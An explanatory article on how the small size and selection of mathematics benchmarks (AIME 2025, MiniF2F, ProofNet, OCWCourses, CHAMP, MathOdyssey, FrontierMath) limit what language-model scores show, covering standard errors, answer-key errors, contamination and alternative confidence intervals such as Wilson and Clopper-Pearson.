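# Statistical Robustness of Mathematics Benchmarks: How the Number and Choice of Problems Limit What a Language Model's Score Shows

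## What does a mathematics benchmark score estimate, and why does the number of problems matter?

A mathematics benchmark, or test set, is a fixed collection of problems with a rule for marking answers. Researchers use benchmarks to score language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's score, or accuracy, is the share of problems it answers correctly. Some benchmarks contain thousands of problems, but many of those for advanced mathematics have fewer than 400, and some have 30. With so few problems, a score can easily differ by several percentage points from the score the same model would get on a much longer test of the same kind. With 30 problems, the difference can exceed ten points.

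### From a problem to a percentage

The documentation page *AIME 2025* describes a public benchmark for language models that uses the 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Each problem is stored with its correct answer, which is a number. The software gives the model each problem with instructions to work step by step and put its final answer after "ANSWER:". It marks the problem correct if that answer matches the stored one, and does not grade the working. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini, scored 26.7% and 10.0%, or 8 and 3 of the 30 problems.

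Other kinds of answer take more effort to mark, since a model may write one half as 1/2 or as 0.5. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,409 problems from US national contests, including 4,780 whose answers a program can check with tools such as SymPy, an algebra library. Some problem sets require proofs, which a proof checker or a human judge marks. In most cases, each problem still gets a 1 or a 0.

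Language models usually generate an answer by picking each next piece of text at random from the likely continuations, so the same model can solve a problem once and miss it the next time. A run is one pass through the test set, with one sampled answer per problem. The score from a single run depends partly on chance, both in how the model's answers were sampled (run-to-run error) and in which problems the test set contains (problem-sampling error).

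### The problems as a sample

A score on those 30 AIME problems is of interest mainly for what it shows about performance on other problems. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* explains that people report a number about particular items because they expect it to generalize. School testing relies on the same idea. According to *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, a technical report from the US school testing programme Smarter Balanced, each test form is a sample of a larger body of content, and students of equal ability should get the same result whichever items they take.

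Miller (2024) set this idea out for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller supposes that someone drew the problems at random from a much larger, hypothetical and unseen collection, called the target population. The score estimates p, the accuracy the model would have over that whole population. Another 30 problems from the same population would have given a somewhat different estimate.

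The alternative is to treat the set as fixed and measure performance only on the problems in it. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the questions in the set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". The same percentage can estimate either, but with different uncertainty. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the two on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

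A contest committee chose the AIME problems, and the makers of many other sets used what they could find, so these problems are not random samples. The target population in Miller's sense is therefore narrower than "mathematics". For AIME, it is something like the problems that the same committee might equally well have set. For conclusions about mathematical ability in general, the margins below are a minimum.

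### How far chance can move a score

The size of the chance error follows from a model of coin tosses. Treat each problem as the toss of a biased coin that comes up heads with probability p. Heads is a correct answer and counts 1, and tails counts 0. The average value of a toss is p. Its variance, meaning the average squared distance from that average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)(0 − p)² = p(1 − p).

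When tosses are independent their variances add, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root brings the result back to the units of the score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is how far a score typically falls, by chance, from p, the value it estimates. Since p is unknown, researchers calculate the standard error using the observed score instead.

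For a single run, we can use one coin to model all the problems, even though they differ in difficulty. If we draw a problem at random from the population and sample one answer to it, the overall chance of a correct answer is p. The result can only be 0 or 1, so its variance is p(1 − p), whatever the mix of easy and hard problems. The formula therefore covers the randomness in both the choice of problems and the sampling of answers. It assumes that the problems are independent, so it fails when they come in related groups.

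Miller uses the central limit theorem to turn a standard error into a range. Under this theorem, the average of many independent marks roughly follows a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over repeated samples of problems, 95% of the intervals built this way should contain the true value.

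For GPT-4.1 nano, which got 8 problems right, *AIME 2025* lists a standard error of 8.2 points, and the interval runs from about 11% to 43%. (The formula above gives 8.1. The listed value fits a common variant that divides by n − 1.) For GPT-4o mini, the listed standard error is 5.6 points, and the interval runs from −1% to 21%. Accuracy can't be negative, so the bell curve is a poor fit here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue for other methods when a set has fewer than a few hundred problems. The simple formula is still good enough to show how the margin depends on n.

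| Number of problems | Standard error at p = 50% (points) | 95% margin at p = 50% (± points) | 95% margin at p = 90% (± points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 18 | 10.7 |
| 244 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 272 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 387 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,100 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The first row matches the size of AIME 2025, and the last matches MATH, a large set of competition problems. The rows for 244, 272 and 387 problems match the MiniF2F test set, OCWCourses and MathOdyssey. The margin is widest at 50%, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of one quarter, and narrows towards 0% and 100%.

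The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many problems. In the table, going from 272 problems to about 1,100 reduces the margin from 5.9 points to 3.0. Reducing it to one point at p = 50% would take about 9,600 problems.

Some existing data give a rough check on the formula. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, turned each into a template, and filled in new values to make 50 versions of the whole set. They thought it noteworthy that scores varied from version to version. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares this variation with what the coin-toss model predicts. Llama-3-8B scored 74% on the original 100 problems, for which the formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 83%. Its scores on the 50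 versions ranged from about 69% to 81%. GPT-4o scored 95% on the original problems, which gives an interval of about 91% to 99%, and its scores on the versions ranged from about 91% to 98%. The variation is therefore unsurprising, which is also what the tutorial concludes using a slightly different kind of interval.

If anything, the scores varied less than the coin-toss model implies. The tutorial says this is probably because answers to problems from the same template are related. All 50 versions used the same 100 templates, so the choice of problems varied little by chance, and the scores would probably have changed more with a fresh set of 100 problems.

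A small problem set widens the spread of scores but does not by itself raise their average. If we averaged a model's scores on every possible 30-problem set, the result would be its true accuracy, p, as it would with 5,000-problem sets. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%. About one 30-problem set in ten would give it 19 or more correct answers (63% or better), and about one in ten would give it 11 or fewer (37% or worse). With 5,000 problems, the corresponding scores are about 51% and 49%. Luck can make a score on a small set too high or too low, so the size of the set alone is no reason to adjust a score downward. Published scores on small sets will tend to be too high if people report only the best of several results, but that bias comes from the selection.

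### Errors that more problems do not remove

A mistake in the answer key is another matter. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems in the original release of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics, were erroneous. Some had fatally ambiguous statements, and others had faults in the answer key or the checking script. (Epoch AI collects such errors as it finds them and updates the benchmark periodically.)

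If 7% of the stored answers in a set are wrong, a model that really solves half of all problems gets no credit for its correct answers to those 7%. Its expected score is 46.5%, which is 3.5 points too low, whether the set has 30 problems or 5,000. Adding problems only narrows the interval around this wrong score. With 30 problems, nobody would notice the error, since the margin is 18 points. With 5,000, the interval would be about 46.5% plus or minus 1.4 points and would almost never contain the true 50%.

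Errors of this kind can also raise scores. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), who built the MathArena benchmark from recurring contests, point out that sets such as AIME 2024 are widely available online, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from memory. If a model has memorized a whole contest, adding more problems that it has also memorized does not correct the score.

Writing b for the error in one direction, the typical total error of a score is

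√(b² + p(1 − p)/n).

Only the second term shrinks as n grows, which bears on a complaint some people make about error bars in general. In *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica (2025) asked why some machine-learning researchers dismiss classical statistics. A commenter answered that systematic error is typically larger than sampling error, so exact figures for sampling error give a false impression of rigour. Jessica shared this worry but asked what else would bring authors' claims into line with their evidence.

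Whether the commenter is right depends on the number of problems. At p = 50%, a 3.5-point error in one direction equals the standard error when n is about 200. With 5,000 problems, the same error is five times the standard error, and the commenter has a good case. With 30 problems, the error would have to exceed 9 points to be larger than the standard error. An error that large is possible if a model has seen the answers, but it is not a safe default assumption, so chance is often the larger problem on small sets.

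### When the problems matter in themselves

A more basic objection is that the benchmark is all that matters, so no error bar is needed. Recht (2025) comes close to this in *Standard error of what now*, which attacks the reporting rules of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Recht's example is AIME, which has 15 questions per exam. Recht argues that it is interesting if a machine can solve even one of them, and that 15 questions don't call for statistics: "Just look at the answers!"

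Reading a model's answers can show what its score leaves out. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved the same five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a score of 83%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined the problems and solutions, using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five solved problems were rated 25 or less, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so many problems at the easier end. Since an AI system had already solved a problem rated 30 on a similar contest, the result revealed little about new capabilities. Epoch AI also attributed the outcome to bad luck, which only makes sense by comparison with other problems that the olympiad might have set, so even someone who reads every answer still has to consider the target population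 of problems.

The objection holds when people care about the particular problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the examples of a driving test whose questions are public and a famous open problem such as P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If a model solved an important open problem, Wang writes, nobody would object to a sample size of one. The same is true of First Proof, a challenge in which AI companies tried their best models on real research questions (Scientific American, *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?*). A correct proof there is a result in its own right. Statistics would be needed only if someone asked how often the model would find the proof again (run-to-run error) or how it would do on other questions.

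People read most mathematics benchmark scores as measures of ability, rather than only as results on a particular set of questions. Wang imagines two models that always give the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right, and the other gets 52. If only those 100 questions matter, the second model is better. But the gap is weak evidence of a difference in ability, because the standard error of each score is 5 points and another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

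Using very hard problems avoids this limitation only temporarily. When no model has solved any problem in a set, a single success is striking however few problems there are. Wang argues that after the initial surprise, such a set has to meet the ordinary statistical standard. If a model solves 14 of 30 problems and its developer reports 47%, the margin of error is about 18 points, however hard the problems were.

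## What do the small advanced-mathematics benchmarks contain?

Research teams released the benchmarks MathOdyssey, OCWCourses, ProofNet, MiniF2F and CHAMP between 2021 and 2024 to test language models on mathematics beyond ordinary school exercises. Researchers usually score models on 186 to 387 problems from each. The benchmarks differ in content. More than half of OCWCourses is chemistry and astronomy, for example, and two of the benchmarks require proofs that a computer can check.

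| Set | Year | Source of the problems | Level | Model's task | Marking | Problems scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathOdyssey | 2024 | New problems by teachers and researchers | High school, olympiad, university | Give or choose an answer | GPT-4 | 387 |
| CHAMP | 2024 | A training book for competitions | High-school competition | Give an answer | GPT-4 | 270 |
| OCWCourses | 2022 | MIT course materials | Undergraduate | Give a number or formula | Program | 272 |
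| MiniF2F | 2021 | Contests, the MATH set, some additions | High school to olympiad | Write a formal proof | Proof checker | 244 of 488 |
| ProofNet | 2023 | Textbooks and the Putnam contest | Undergraduate | Write a formal proof | Proof checker | Usually 186 of 371 |

### Sets with an answer to mark

*MathOdyssey* (Fang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) contains 387 problems by school teachers, university professors and researchers, whom the organizers of GAIC Math, an AI contest, invited to write new problems. A separate team reviewed the problems. The paper's percentages correspond to 148 olympiad problems, 138 high-school problems and 101 university problems. School and olympiad algebra make up 151 problems, while number theory has only 4. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, had the paper's best number-theory score, 25%, from solving one of the four.

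One olympiad problem is to find how many whole numbers you must pick from 1 to 2024, no two sharing a factor above 1, to be sure that at least one is prime. The answer is 16. You can pick 15 numbers without a prime: 1 and the squares of the 14 primes up to 43. You can't pick 16 without a prime, because every non-prime above 1 in this range is a multiple of one of those 14 primes, and two multiples of the same prime share a factor. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 307.

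About 244 of the problems require an open answer like this one. Another 127 are multiple-choice and 16 are true-or-false. If every multiple-choice question has four options, as the printed examples do, random guessing would score about 10% on the whole set. Fang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each answer with the stored one and instructed it to accept equivalent forms.

Guessing matters more on *CHAMP* (Mao, Kim and Zhou, 2024), which contains 270 problems from Engel's *Problem-Solving Strategies*, a classic training book for high-school competitions. There are 80 problems in number theory, 50 each on polynomials, sequences and inequalities, 40 in combinatorics, and none in geometry. Many of the book's problems ask for a proof, so Mao and colleagues rewrote them where they could. For example, "Prove that f(x) is at least 1" became "What is the smallest value of f(x)?" Such questions often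 have simple answers. A program that always gave the most common answer of the required type would score 33.0%, while GPT-3.5 scored 28.5% when given only the problem.

Mao and colleagues built CHAMP to test whether models can use hints, so they wrote hints and relevant general facts for the problems and tried 17 prompts. GPT-4 scored 41.9% with the problem alone, 51.9% with hints and 65.6% with the first two thirds of a solution. Two CHAMP scores are therefore comparable only if the prompts gave the same help. For marking, the model under test sums up its answer in one sentence, and GPT-4 compares that sentence with the stored answer. Mao and colleagues checked 500 examples by hand and found each step more than 97% accurate.

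OCWCourses contains 272 problems that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, collected from OpenCourseWare, MIT's online course materials. They kept only problems whose answers a program can check without a model as judge. Of these, 191 have numerical answers and 81 have a formula or an equation as the answer. The program strips the units from numbers and compares formulas using SymPy. It compares numbers strictly, so it can reject a correct answer that the model rounded differently.

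Google Research made the set to test Minerva, a language model it had trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Only 48 of the problems come from a mathematics course, on differential equations. Another 97 come from solid-state chemistry, 53 from introductory astronomy, 26 from dynamics and control, 18 from microeconomics, and a total of 30 from special relativity, physical chemistry, ecology, and information and entropy. Many recent papers call the set "Minerva" and often list it beside AIME and MATH, which makes it look like a mathematics benchmark.

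In *RIMO*, Chen, Qin and Shu (2025) object to the variety of answers in sets such as OCWCourses and MathOdyssey. The answers include fractions, radicals and intervals, so researchers sometimes use a model to judge them. Chen and colleagues avoided this by rewriting 335 IMO problems so that each has a single whole number as its answer. This turned some proofs into calculations, as in CHAMP.

### Sets with a proof to check

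In MiniF2F and ProofNet, the model receives a theorem written in a formal language, a kind of programming language for mathematics, and must write a proof in the same language. A program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Most recent work uses Lean, which is both a formal language and a checker. Researchers still have to decide what counts as a fair proof. For example, the evaluation in *daVinci-Prover* (2026) rejects any proof that introduces a new axiom, because a model could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove.

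Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) built *MiniF2F* by translating 488 problem statements into formal language by hand. They split the statements at random into a validation half and a test half of 244 each, with the same mix of sources and difficulty in both. Developers can use the validation half to choose between versions of a model and keep the test half for the final score. For example, *NanoProof* (2026) trained a small prover three times, picked one version by its validation score, and reported 50.8% on the test half.

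Only 20 of the 244 test problems in MiniF2F come from the IMO, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Olympiad-level mathematics". Another 60 come from AIME and the easier American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). MATH is the largest source, with 130 problems, 25 of them from its easiest level. Zheng and colleagues added the remaining 34 themselves. Nearly all the problems are algebra, number theory or inequalities, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to express in most formal languages at the time.

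One short MiniF2F problem is to prove that if a² + b² = 2, then ab is at most 1. On paper, the proof takes one line: (a − b)² can't be negative, so 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2. GPT-f, the OpenAI prover that Zheng and colleagues tested, solved it in Lean by passing three squares, including (a − b)², to one of Lean's automatic tools. It found no proof in Metamath, a formal language without such tools. With one attempt per statement, GPT-f proved 24.6% of the test half in Lean and 1.3% in Metamath, so a MiniF2F score depends heavily on the formal language.

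Formal statements can also be easier than the original problems. If a contest asks for all numbers with some property, there is no theorem to prove until someone supplies the answer. For such problems in MiniF2F, Zheng and colleagues wrote the correct answer into the statement and left the model to prove it, which they admit is sometimes much easier than finding the answer. A model may therefore prove an IMO statement in MiniF2F without doing everything the contestants had to do.

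*ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) contains 371 theorems. Most come from exercises in eight well-known undergraduate textbooks on analysis, linear algebra, abstract algebra and topology, and some come from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in North America. Each entry has a formal statement, the same statement in English and an English proof. Azerbayev and colleagues left out exercises that ask for an unknown quantity, and subjects that Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, covered poorly. They also avoided theorems that were in mathlib or likely to enter it, because models might have seen them in training.

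The 2023 ProofNet paper presents the 371 theorems as one set. *ProofNet#*, a corrected version for Lean 4 (the current generation of Lean) shared by the user PAug on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, has 185 theorems for validation and 186 for testing. *daVinci-Prover* and *Diffusion-Proof* (2026) both score models on 186 problems, while other papers, such as *Compile to Compress* (2026), list ProofNet at its full size of 371. The error bar depends on which number applies. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin is about 7.2 points with 186 problems and 5.1 points with 371. The same confusion affects MiniF2F, which Fang and colleagues list at 488 test problems in their comparison of datasets.

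### How much of this is university mathematics?

Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) criticized all five sets in *U-MATH*, which introduced a benchmark of 1,100 university-level problems. They objected that each set has fewer than 400 problems, that most of the sets focus on olympiad-style problems instead of university coursework, and that all of them rely on public material that models may have seen in training.

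The complaint about size is correct if we count only the problems that researchers score, although MiniF2F has 488 problems in total. The complaint about olympiad problems fits some benchmarks much better than others. All of CHAMP's problems come from a competition training book, and 210 of the 244 problems in MiniF2F's test set come from contests or from the MATH dataset. Olympiad problems are the largest group in MathOdyssey but make up only 38% of it. ProofNet consists mainly of textbook exercises, and OCWCourses contains no competition problems.

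Fang and colleagues state that the MathOdyssey problems are original and come from no earlier dataset or textbook, so the complaint that they were taken from public material was wrong. But they also put the problems online with full solutions in 2024, so later models may well have trained on them. U-MATH now has the same weakness, because Chernyshev and colleagues released its previously unpublished problems as open data.

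Chernyshev and colleagues also counted the university-level, text-only problems in each set that are open-ended, meaning the model has no options to choose from. Their own set has 900 such problems, more than three times the largest count among the five. The original papers support some of these figures better than others.

| Set | Count in U-MATH | What the original paper shows |
|---|---|---|
| OCWCourses | 272 | 272 undergraduate problems, of which 48 are from a mathematics course |
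| ProofNet | About 180 | 371 theorems, nearly all from undergraduate textbooks; all require proofs |
| MathOdyssey | About 50 | 101 university-level problems, an unstated share of them open-ended |
| MiniF2F | 0 | Some undergraduate material, at most 34 of the 244 test problems |
| CHAMP | 0 | 0 |

OCWCourses has the largest difference between its total number of problems and the number that test university mathematics. All 272 problems are at university level, but only the 48 on differential equations come from a mathematics course. Including the heavily mathematical courses on dynamics and control and on information and entropy raises the number to 77. At a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 14 percentage points with 48 problems and 11 with 77.

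Chernyshev and colleagues classed about half of ProofNet's problems as university level and apparently treated the rest as "college" level. Azerbayev and colleagues make no such distinction, and nothing in their source list supports one. Counting all 371 problems, or the 186 in the test half, would fit their paper better. But the problems are all proofs, so the count would be zero if "open-ended" meant a question with an answer to find, as it does in most of U-MATH.

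The figure of 50 for MathOdyssey is also hard to explain. In the U-MATH table, all of the set's problems count as open-ended and about 25% as university level, which would give about 97 open-ended university problems. Fang and colleagues report that 63% of all their problems are open-ended. If that share held at every level, about 64 university problems would be open-ended. The true number is probably higher, since all the university-level examples in their paper are open-ended and the multiple-choice examples are from high school.

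Even with these corrections, the sets are still inadequate tests of university mathematics. MathOdyssey has at most 101 suitable problems, spread across five subject areas with 14 to 25 problems each.

### Why the sets are small

Somebody with the right training has to write or select each problem, supply a reliable answer and check the result. The clearest figures come from Zheng and colleagues, who report that formalizing one statement for MiniF2F took about 15 minutes on average and reviewing it took about half that time. For 488 statements, that comes to roughly 183 hours, or four to five weeks of full-time work. At the same rate, 5,000 statements would take nearly a year. A large company could manage that, but it is a lot of work for a small academic team. These estimates also leave out the time spent on problems that turned out to be unsuitable.

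It is also a low estimate of what doing the job well requires. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) later found in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* that the formal and English statements disagreed for more than half of the problems, and they published a corrected version.

Azerbayev and colleagues couldn't automate the translation of ProofNet's theorems from English into Lean. They tried several language models, and the best method translated 16.1% of the theorems correctly. A human expert had to judge even those attempts, because Lean can check that a formal statement is grammatical but not that it means the same as the English one. Models have improved greatly since then, so formalization should now take less work, but someone still has to check that the meanings match.

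Final-answer sets also take a lot of work to build. Mao and colleagues wrote everything in CHAMP themselves because the work required so much mathematical expertise. The book's solutions often skip steps and contain occasional misprints, so they checked and wrote out a full solution to each problem, with six steps on average. They also read 540 solutions by models and marked the first wrong step in each faulty one. Only three people did all this, so 270 problems is a respectable number.

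Lewkowycz and colleagues paid contractors to prepare the OCWCourses problems, each of which had to make sense on its own. Many referred to lecture notes or a textbook, so the contractors had to find the missing information and add it. They were told to delete a problem if this took more than about five minutes.

U-MATH shows that a bigger supply of raw problems helps only up to a point. Chernyshev and colleagues started with tens of thousands of problems from a company that provides teaching software to US universities. They filtered these automatically, ran five small language models on the rest, and kept the 150 hardest text problems in each of six subjects, plus 200 problems with images. Human experts then checked the selected problems for errors, and university teachers judged whether they were suitable for students. U-MATH is about four times the size of CHAMP or OCWCourses, so its margin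 of error is about half as large.

### Which sets still separate strong models?

Scores on MiniF2F have risen from under 30% to almost 100% in four years. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) collects most of the published results shown in the table below. The first row is from Zheng and colleagues, and the last is from *OProver* (2026).

| System | Date | Attempts per problem | Solved on the MiniF2F test half |
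|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | 2021 | 8 | 29.2% |
| Lean-STaR | July 2024 | 64 | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview | April 2025 | 8,192 | 80.7% |
| Delta-Prover | July 2025 | 16,384 | 95.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | August 2025 | 1,024 | 92.6% |
| Seed-Prover | 2025 | "Medium" setting | 99.6% |
| OProver-32B | May 2026 | 32 | 93.3% |

These figures are pass@k scores, which count a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. This suits formal proofs because the checker can identify a correct attempt automatically. But pass@k gives higher scores than a single run, and k ranges from 8 to 16,384 in the table. The teams also used different versions of Lean and different amounts of computing power, so small differences between rows mean little.

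Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 problems, so a better system could solve only one more. Recent progress is more visible in how few attempts systems need. OProver-32B scored slightly higher with 32 attempts than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B did with 1,024.

General models have reached this range too. In March, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reported that general reasoning models did much worse than specialized provers when each had 32 attempts. By June, *VERITAS* (2026) had combined general models with a search procedure that uses feedback from the proof checker. With no special training in formal proof, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 86.9% of MiniF2F and GPT-6 Luna solved 82.8%, a difference of 10 problems.

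*Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) gives the most direct evidence of how little of MiniF2F still distinguishes strong systems. It compares four provers, two from the Pythagoras family and two from the Goedel family, on the benchmark's 244 problems. All four solved the same 203 problems and failed on the same 22, so only the remaining 19 could affect their order. When the researchers altered the problems slightly, the number on which strong systems differed roughly doubled.

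MiniF2F is still useful for weaker systems. NanoProof scores 50.8%, which leaves plenty of room for the score to rise if a change in training or search helps.

Provers have much more room to improve on ProofNet than on MiniF2F. OProver-32B solved 93.3% of MiniF2F but only 33.2% of ProofNet with the same 32 attempts, and its ProofNet score was the second best in its comparison, behind LongCat-Flash-Prover. *Compile to Compress* describes a method that raised a Goedel prover's ProofNet score by more than half, which would be impossible on a set where the prover already solved 90%. So ProofNet still separates strong open provers. However, these results come from openly available models with a fixed number of attempts, and the leading companies' best models may do far better.

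For the three sets with final answers, the scores in the original papers come from models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The best score on MathOdyssey was 55.8%, from a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialized in mathematics, and the best on CHAMP was 58.1%, from GPT-4 Turbo without hints. On OCWCourses, Minerva got 30.8% by generating 64 answers to each problem and choosing the most common one.

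Results on similar problems suggest that models have little room left to improve on these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues list scores above 90% on MATH for two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o1 reached 93.1% on the text problems in U-MATH. The best models of 2026 can therefore probably solve most of CHAMP and the easier parts of MathOdyssey. Scores on OCWCourses are harder to predict, because its strict marking of numerical answers could keep even an excellent model well below 100%. Researchers still use these sets for other purposes. *Not All Gap Correction Helps* (2026), for example, studies how models use outside information and includes CHAMP among its datasets.

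Newer formal-proof benchmarks are harder but not always much larger. *daVinci-Prover* tests models on five benchmarks: MathOlympiadBench (360 problems), ProverBench (325), PutnamBench (672), MiniF2F and ProofNet. All but PutnamBench have fewer than 400 problems.

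## How wide should the error bar on a single score be?

The usual error bar, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well when a model solves about half of a few hundred problems. It is too narrow near 0% and 100%, and it has zero width for a perfect score. This matters more now that the best models score close to 100% on many mathematics benchmarks. Better intervals have existed for decades, and the most useful one, the Wilson interval, takes hardly more effort to calculate.

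### Four intervals

Suppose a model answers k of n problems correctly, so its score is s = k/n. Let p again be its true accuracy over the target population. All four intervals below assume that the problems are independent and that each answer is either right or wrong.

The first is the interval used so far, the normal approximation, which statisticians also call the Wald interval:

s ± 1.96 √(s(1 − s)/n).

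The weakness of this interval is that its standard error comes from the score itself. If a model gets every problem right, s(1 − s) is zero, so the interval has zero width. If it gets nearly every problem right, the interval is narrow because the score is high, even though luck may have contributed to that score.

Edwin Wilson published a remedy in 1927. Take each possible value of p in turn, calculate the standard error from that value instead of from the score, and keep the value if the score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For example, suppose a model solves all 244 problems in the MiniF2F test half. If p were 97%, the standard error would be 1.1 points, and a score of 100% would be 2.7 standard errors too high, so 97% is out. If p were 99%, the standard error would be 0.64 points and the score only 1.6 standard errors too high, so 99% stays in. The limits are the values of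 p at which the distance is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Finding them means solving a quadratic equation, and the solution is

(k + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96/(n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96).

The unusual constants come from 1.96² = 3.84. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the formula in terms of imaginary extra observations: the centre of the interval is roughly the score the model would have if we added four problems to the set, two answered correctly and two incorrectly. This pulls the centre towards 50%, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when n is large. The limits never go below 0% or above 100%.

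(A simplified version, the Agresti-Coull interval, really does add two right and two wrong answers and then applies the normal formula. Anglin prefers it for its simplicity. It can still go slightly above 100%, however.)

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the value of p at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of getting k or more problems right. Its upper limit is the value at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting k or fewer right. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% for every p and every n. Because a model can only solve a whole number of problems, the coverage usually can't be exactly 95%, so the method has to exceed it, which makes the interval wider.

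The Bayesian interval starts from a different idea. Before seeing any results, treat every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. A model with accuracy p gets a particular k problems right and the other n − k wrong with probability

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

so after the test, the plausibility of each p is proportional to this expression. The resulting curve is the Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. Given the starting assumption, p has a 95% probability of lying in this particular interval. Ordinary confidence intervals don't support that statement, although people often read them that way.

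### From half right to all right

The table applies each formula to four results. The first is GPT-4o mini's score on the 30 AIME problems, and the second is a score of exactly half on OCWCourses.

| Correct | Score | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 30 | 10.0% | −0.7% to 20.7% | 3.5% to 25.6% | 2.1% to 26.5% | 3.6% to 25.8% |
| 136 of 272 | 50.0% | 44.1% to 55.9% | 44.1% to 55.9% | 43.9% to 56.1% | 44.1% to 55.9% |
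| 40 of 41 | 97.6% | 92.8% to 102.3% | 87.4% to 99.6% | 87.1% to 99.9% | 87.4% to 99.4% |
| 244 of 244 | 100.0% | 100% to 100% | 98.5% to 100% | 98.5% to 100% | 98.5% to 99.99% |

When a model answers 136 of 272 problems correctly, the choice of method makes no practical difference, because the intervals differ by at most 0.2 points at either end and the margin of error is 6 points.

With 244 of 244 correct, the normal interval would mean that the model could never fail on a problem of this kind. The other three intervals have a lower limit of about 98.5%, so a model that fails on one problem in 70 could have produced the same perfect score. The Bayesian interval stops just short of 100% only because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. For a perfect score, it makes more sense to leave out all 5% at the lower end, which gives 98.8% to 100%.

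Seed-Prover solved 243 of 244 problems, the best MiniF2F result listed earlier, which gives a Wilson interval of 97.7% to 99.9%. Solving the remaining problem would raise the lower limit by less than one percentage point.

The row for 40 of 41 is also a real result. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and tested it on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest of the benchmark's four levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, gives OpenAI's figure as 97.6%, which could be either 40 of 41 or 41 of 42.

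Astra almost certainly solved 40 of 41 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and published scores normally come from the 41 private ones. The 90.2% that 量子位 lists for Claude Fable 5 also fits a set of 41, since 37 of 41 gives that score and no whole number out of 42 does.

Whether the set has 41 or 42 problems hardly affects the interval. With 41 of 42 correct, the Wilson limits would be 87.7% and 99.6%. In both cases, the normal interval's lower limit is more than five points too high, and its upper limit is above 100%.

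For scores this high, it helps to look at the failure rate. Astra's observed failure rate is 2.4%, with a Wilson interval from 0.4% to 12.6%, so the data are consistent with a model that fails on one in 230 such problems or on one in eight. A near-perfect score is a very imprecise measurement of how often the model fails, though people sometimes treat it as precise because its margin in percentage points is small.

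量子位 also reports that AI models have solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, now that Astra has solved the last remaining one. This total pools many attempts by many models, so it doesn't mean that any single model scored 100%.

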